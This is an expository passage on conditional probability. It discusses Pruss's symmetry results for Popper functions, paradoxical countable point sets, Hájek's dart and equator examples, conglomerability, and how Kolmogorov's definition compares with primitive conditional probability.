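Two-place functions preserve symmetries better than infinitesimals do because they can treat a set and one of its proper subsets as equally probable. Ordinary length and area do better still, since they preserve the symmetries in all the geometric cases. Pruss counts this as an advantage of the standard theory. He sees no relevant difference between throwing a dart at an interval and throwing one at a square that would justify abandoning symmetry only for the square.

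A weaker requirement is that P(A given B) stays the same if we move A and B together. This is easier to satisfy, but it allows absurd results. Pruss constructs a two-place function for the lottery on all whole numbers that meets this requirement and makes any two tickets equally likely. But given that the winner is either a negative number or one of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring each time, the function assigns probability 1 to the winner not being negative.

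### Finite sets on a flat surface

Popper functions can avoid these contradictions by making the paradoxical set abnormal, which means that everything has probability 1 given that set. In two dimensions, this solution has very bad consequences.

A set of only countably many points in an infinite plane can be paradoxical, meaning that it splits into two parts that are each a copy of the whole set. To build one, we take a centre point and every point we can reach from it by a finite series of two moves, a step of one unit to the right and a turn about the centre through a fixed angle. For a suitable angle, we can never reach the same point both by a route that ends in a step and by a route that ends in a turn. The points whose routes end in a step are a shifted copy of the whole set, and the remaining points, including the centre, are a rotated copy of it.

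If the collection is abnormal, so is every point in it, because an abnormal condition has probability 0 given any normal one, and the collection has probability 1 given any of its points. By symmetry, every other point on the surface is abnormal too. Any pair of points must then also be abnormal, because otherwise each point would have probability 0 given the pair, and the two probabilities would add up to 0 instead of 1. The same argument covers any finite set of points. Given that a dart landed on one of two points, every proposition would therefore have probability 1, including that the dart missed both.

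Pruss proved this result assuming that the function treats all positions and directions alike, including mirror images, and that its algebra contains every countable set. The surface can be bounded, since Winfried Just constructed a bounded paradoxical set in the plane in 1988. Rejecting the axiom of choice doesn't avoid the result, because these sets are countable and we can construct them without the axiom. Excluding them from the algebra is also hard, since any sigma algebra that contains all single points contains every countable set of points.

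Hájek's dart example isn't affected, because the dart lands on an interval, where a symmetric function exists. That function gives a probability of 1/2 that the dart hit 1/4, given that it hit 1/4 or 3/4. On a square board, we could keep the answer 1/2 for pairs of points by requiring symmetry only when we slide sets without turning them.

Pruss's results only partly affect Hájek's equator example. Showing that the western hemisphere has probability 1/2 given the equator requires only symmetry under rotations about the globe's axis, which a two-place function defined for all conditions can preserve. Myrvold showed that a function can even preserve symmetry under every rotation of the sphere if the only conditions are circles and their arcs. But no function can preserve symmetry under every rotation and also give sensible values for every countable set of points. So Pruss's results don't refute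 Hájek's examples, but they undermine the hope that one function could extend the symmetry behind them to all conditions.

### Values that the axioms leave free

Even where a symmetric function exists, Popper's axioms don't require anyone to use it, because we can always replace its values for conditions of probability zero with those of another Popper function. Pruss regards failures of conglomerability as another sign that these values have no connection with the function's other values.

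The example of a point chosen at random from a square shows how bad the combinations can be. The event A, that the point is closer to the left side than to the bottom, has probability 1/2, and its natural probability given the horizontal line at height y is y. But for each line above the bottom edge, we can instead put all the conditional probability on the part of the line that lies in A. A then has probability 1 given every such line, although its unconditional probability is still 1/2. Someone with these credences violates none of Popper's axioms, even though they know that an exact measurement of the height will make them certain of A.

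Kolmogorov's integral equation rules this out, because the values have to average to 1/2. A supporter of primitive conditional probability can add the same equation as a requirement for partitions that represent real experiments. This seems the best response, and Dubins's theorem guarantees that it is possible for any one partition in which suitable values exist. But then unconditional probabilities constrain conditional ones through the partition, much as Kolmogorov proposed.

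Any account of conditioning on an event of probability zero requires information beyond the event and the unconditional probabilities. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) compares ways of conditioning by what information they require. Kolmogorov's definition requires a smaller sigma algebra, and even then the values can vary on a set of probability zero. For the sphere, the paper accepts the appeal to rotations only if the problem statement includes a geometry that rotations leave unchanged. A Popper function requires neither a smaller algebra nor a geometry, but only because we have to specify the conditional probabilities themselves.

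### A value for every condition

Easwaran thinks that some conditional probabilities don't exist, such as those given a proposition that someone has completely ruled out or given a non-measurable set. A function defined for every condition supplies values in these cases anyway. We usually can't say what the values are, because the proofs that such functions exist rely on the axiom of choice or something similar. Janusz Pawlikowski's work implies that one could construct the pieces of the Banach–Tarski paradox from any such function on the surface of a sphere. Easwaran argues that mathematical objects of this kind can't describe anyone's credences or any physical chances. By contrast, we can calculate Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities when a density generates the unconditional ones.

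This objection counts against functions that cover every condition, but not against taking conditional probability as primitive. De Finetti's approach lets people leave out conditional probabilities for pairs they have no opinion about, and Hájek already needs such gaps to handle Joe's coin. He could still hold that P(B given B) is 1 whenever B could be true, without claiming that every other event has a probability given B.

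| Issue | Two-place function for every condition | Kolmogorov's definition |
|---|---|---|
| What we must add to the unconditional probabilities | The values given each condition of probability zero | A partition, plus the values at exceptional members |
| Conglomerability | Fails in some partitions for distributions like the dart's | Holds in the chosen partition |
| Additivity | In general only finite | Countable |
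| A possible condition given itself | Always 1 | Can be 0 for some algebras |
| An isolated supposition of probability zero | Has a value, which the axioms may not determine | The equation doesn't constrain the value |
| Existence | Guaranteed by the axiom of choice, usually without an explicit description | Can fail if we add non-measurable sets, but we can often calculate the values |

Hájek concedes that primitive conditional probabilities don't solve every problem. For instance, they don't fully solve his puzzle about the million-dollar gamble on the dart landing on 1/2, because the gamble's expected value is still zero. We could instead compare two options on the supposition that their payoffs differ, which correctly favours the gamble. But this rule has the same defect that Thong found in comparisons between events. It can count two bets as exactly equal in value to a third, yet count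 one of the two as better than the other.
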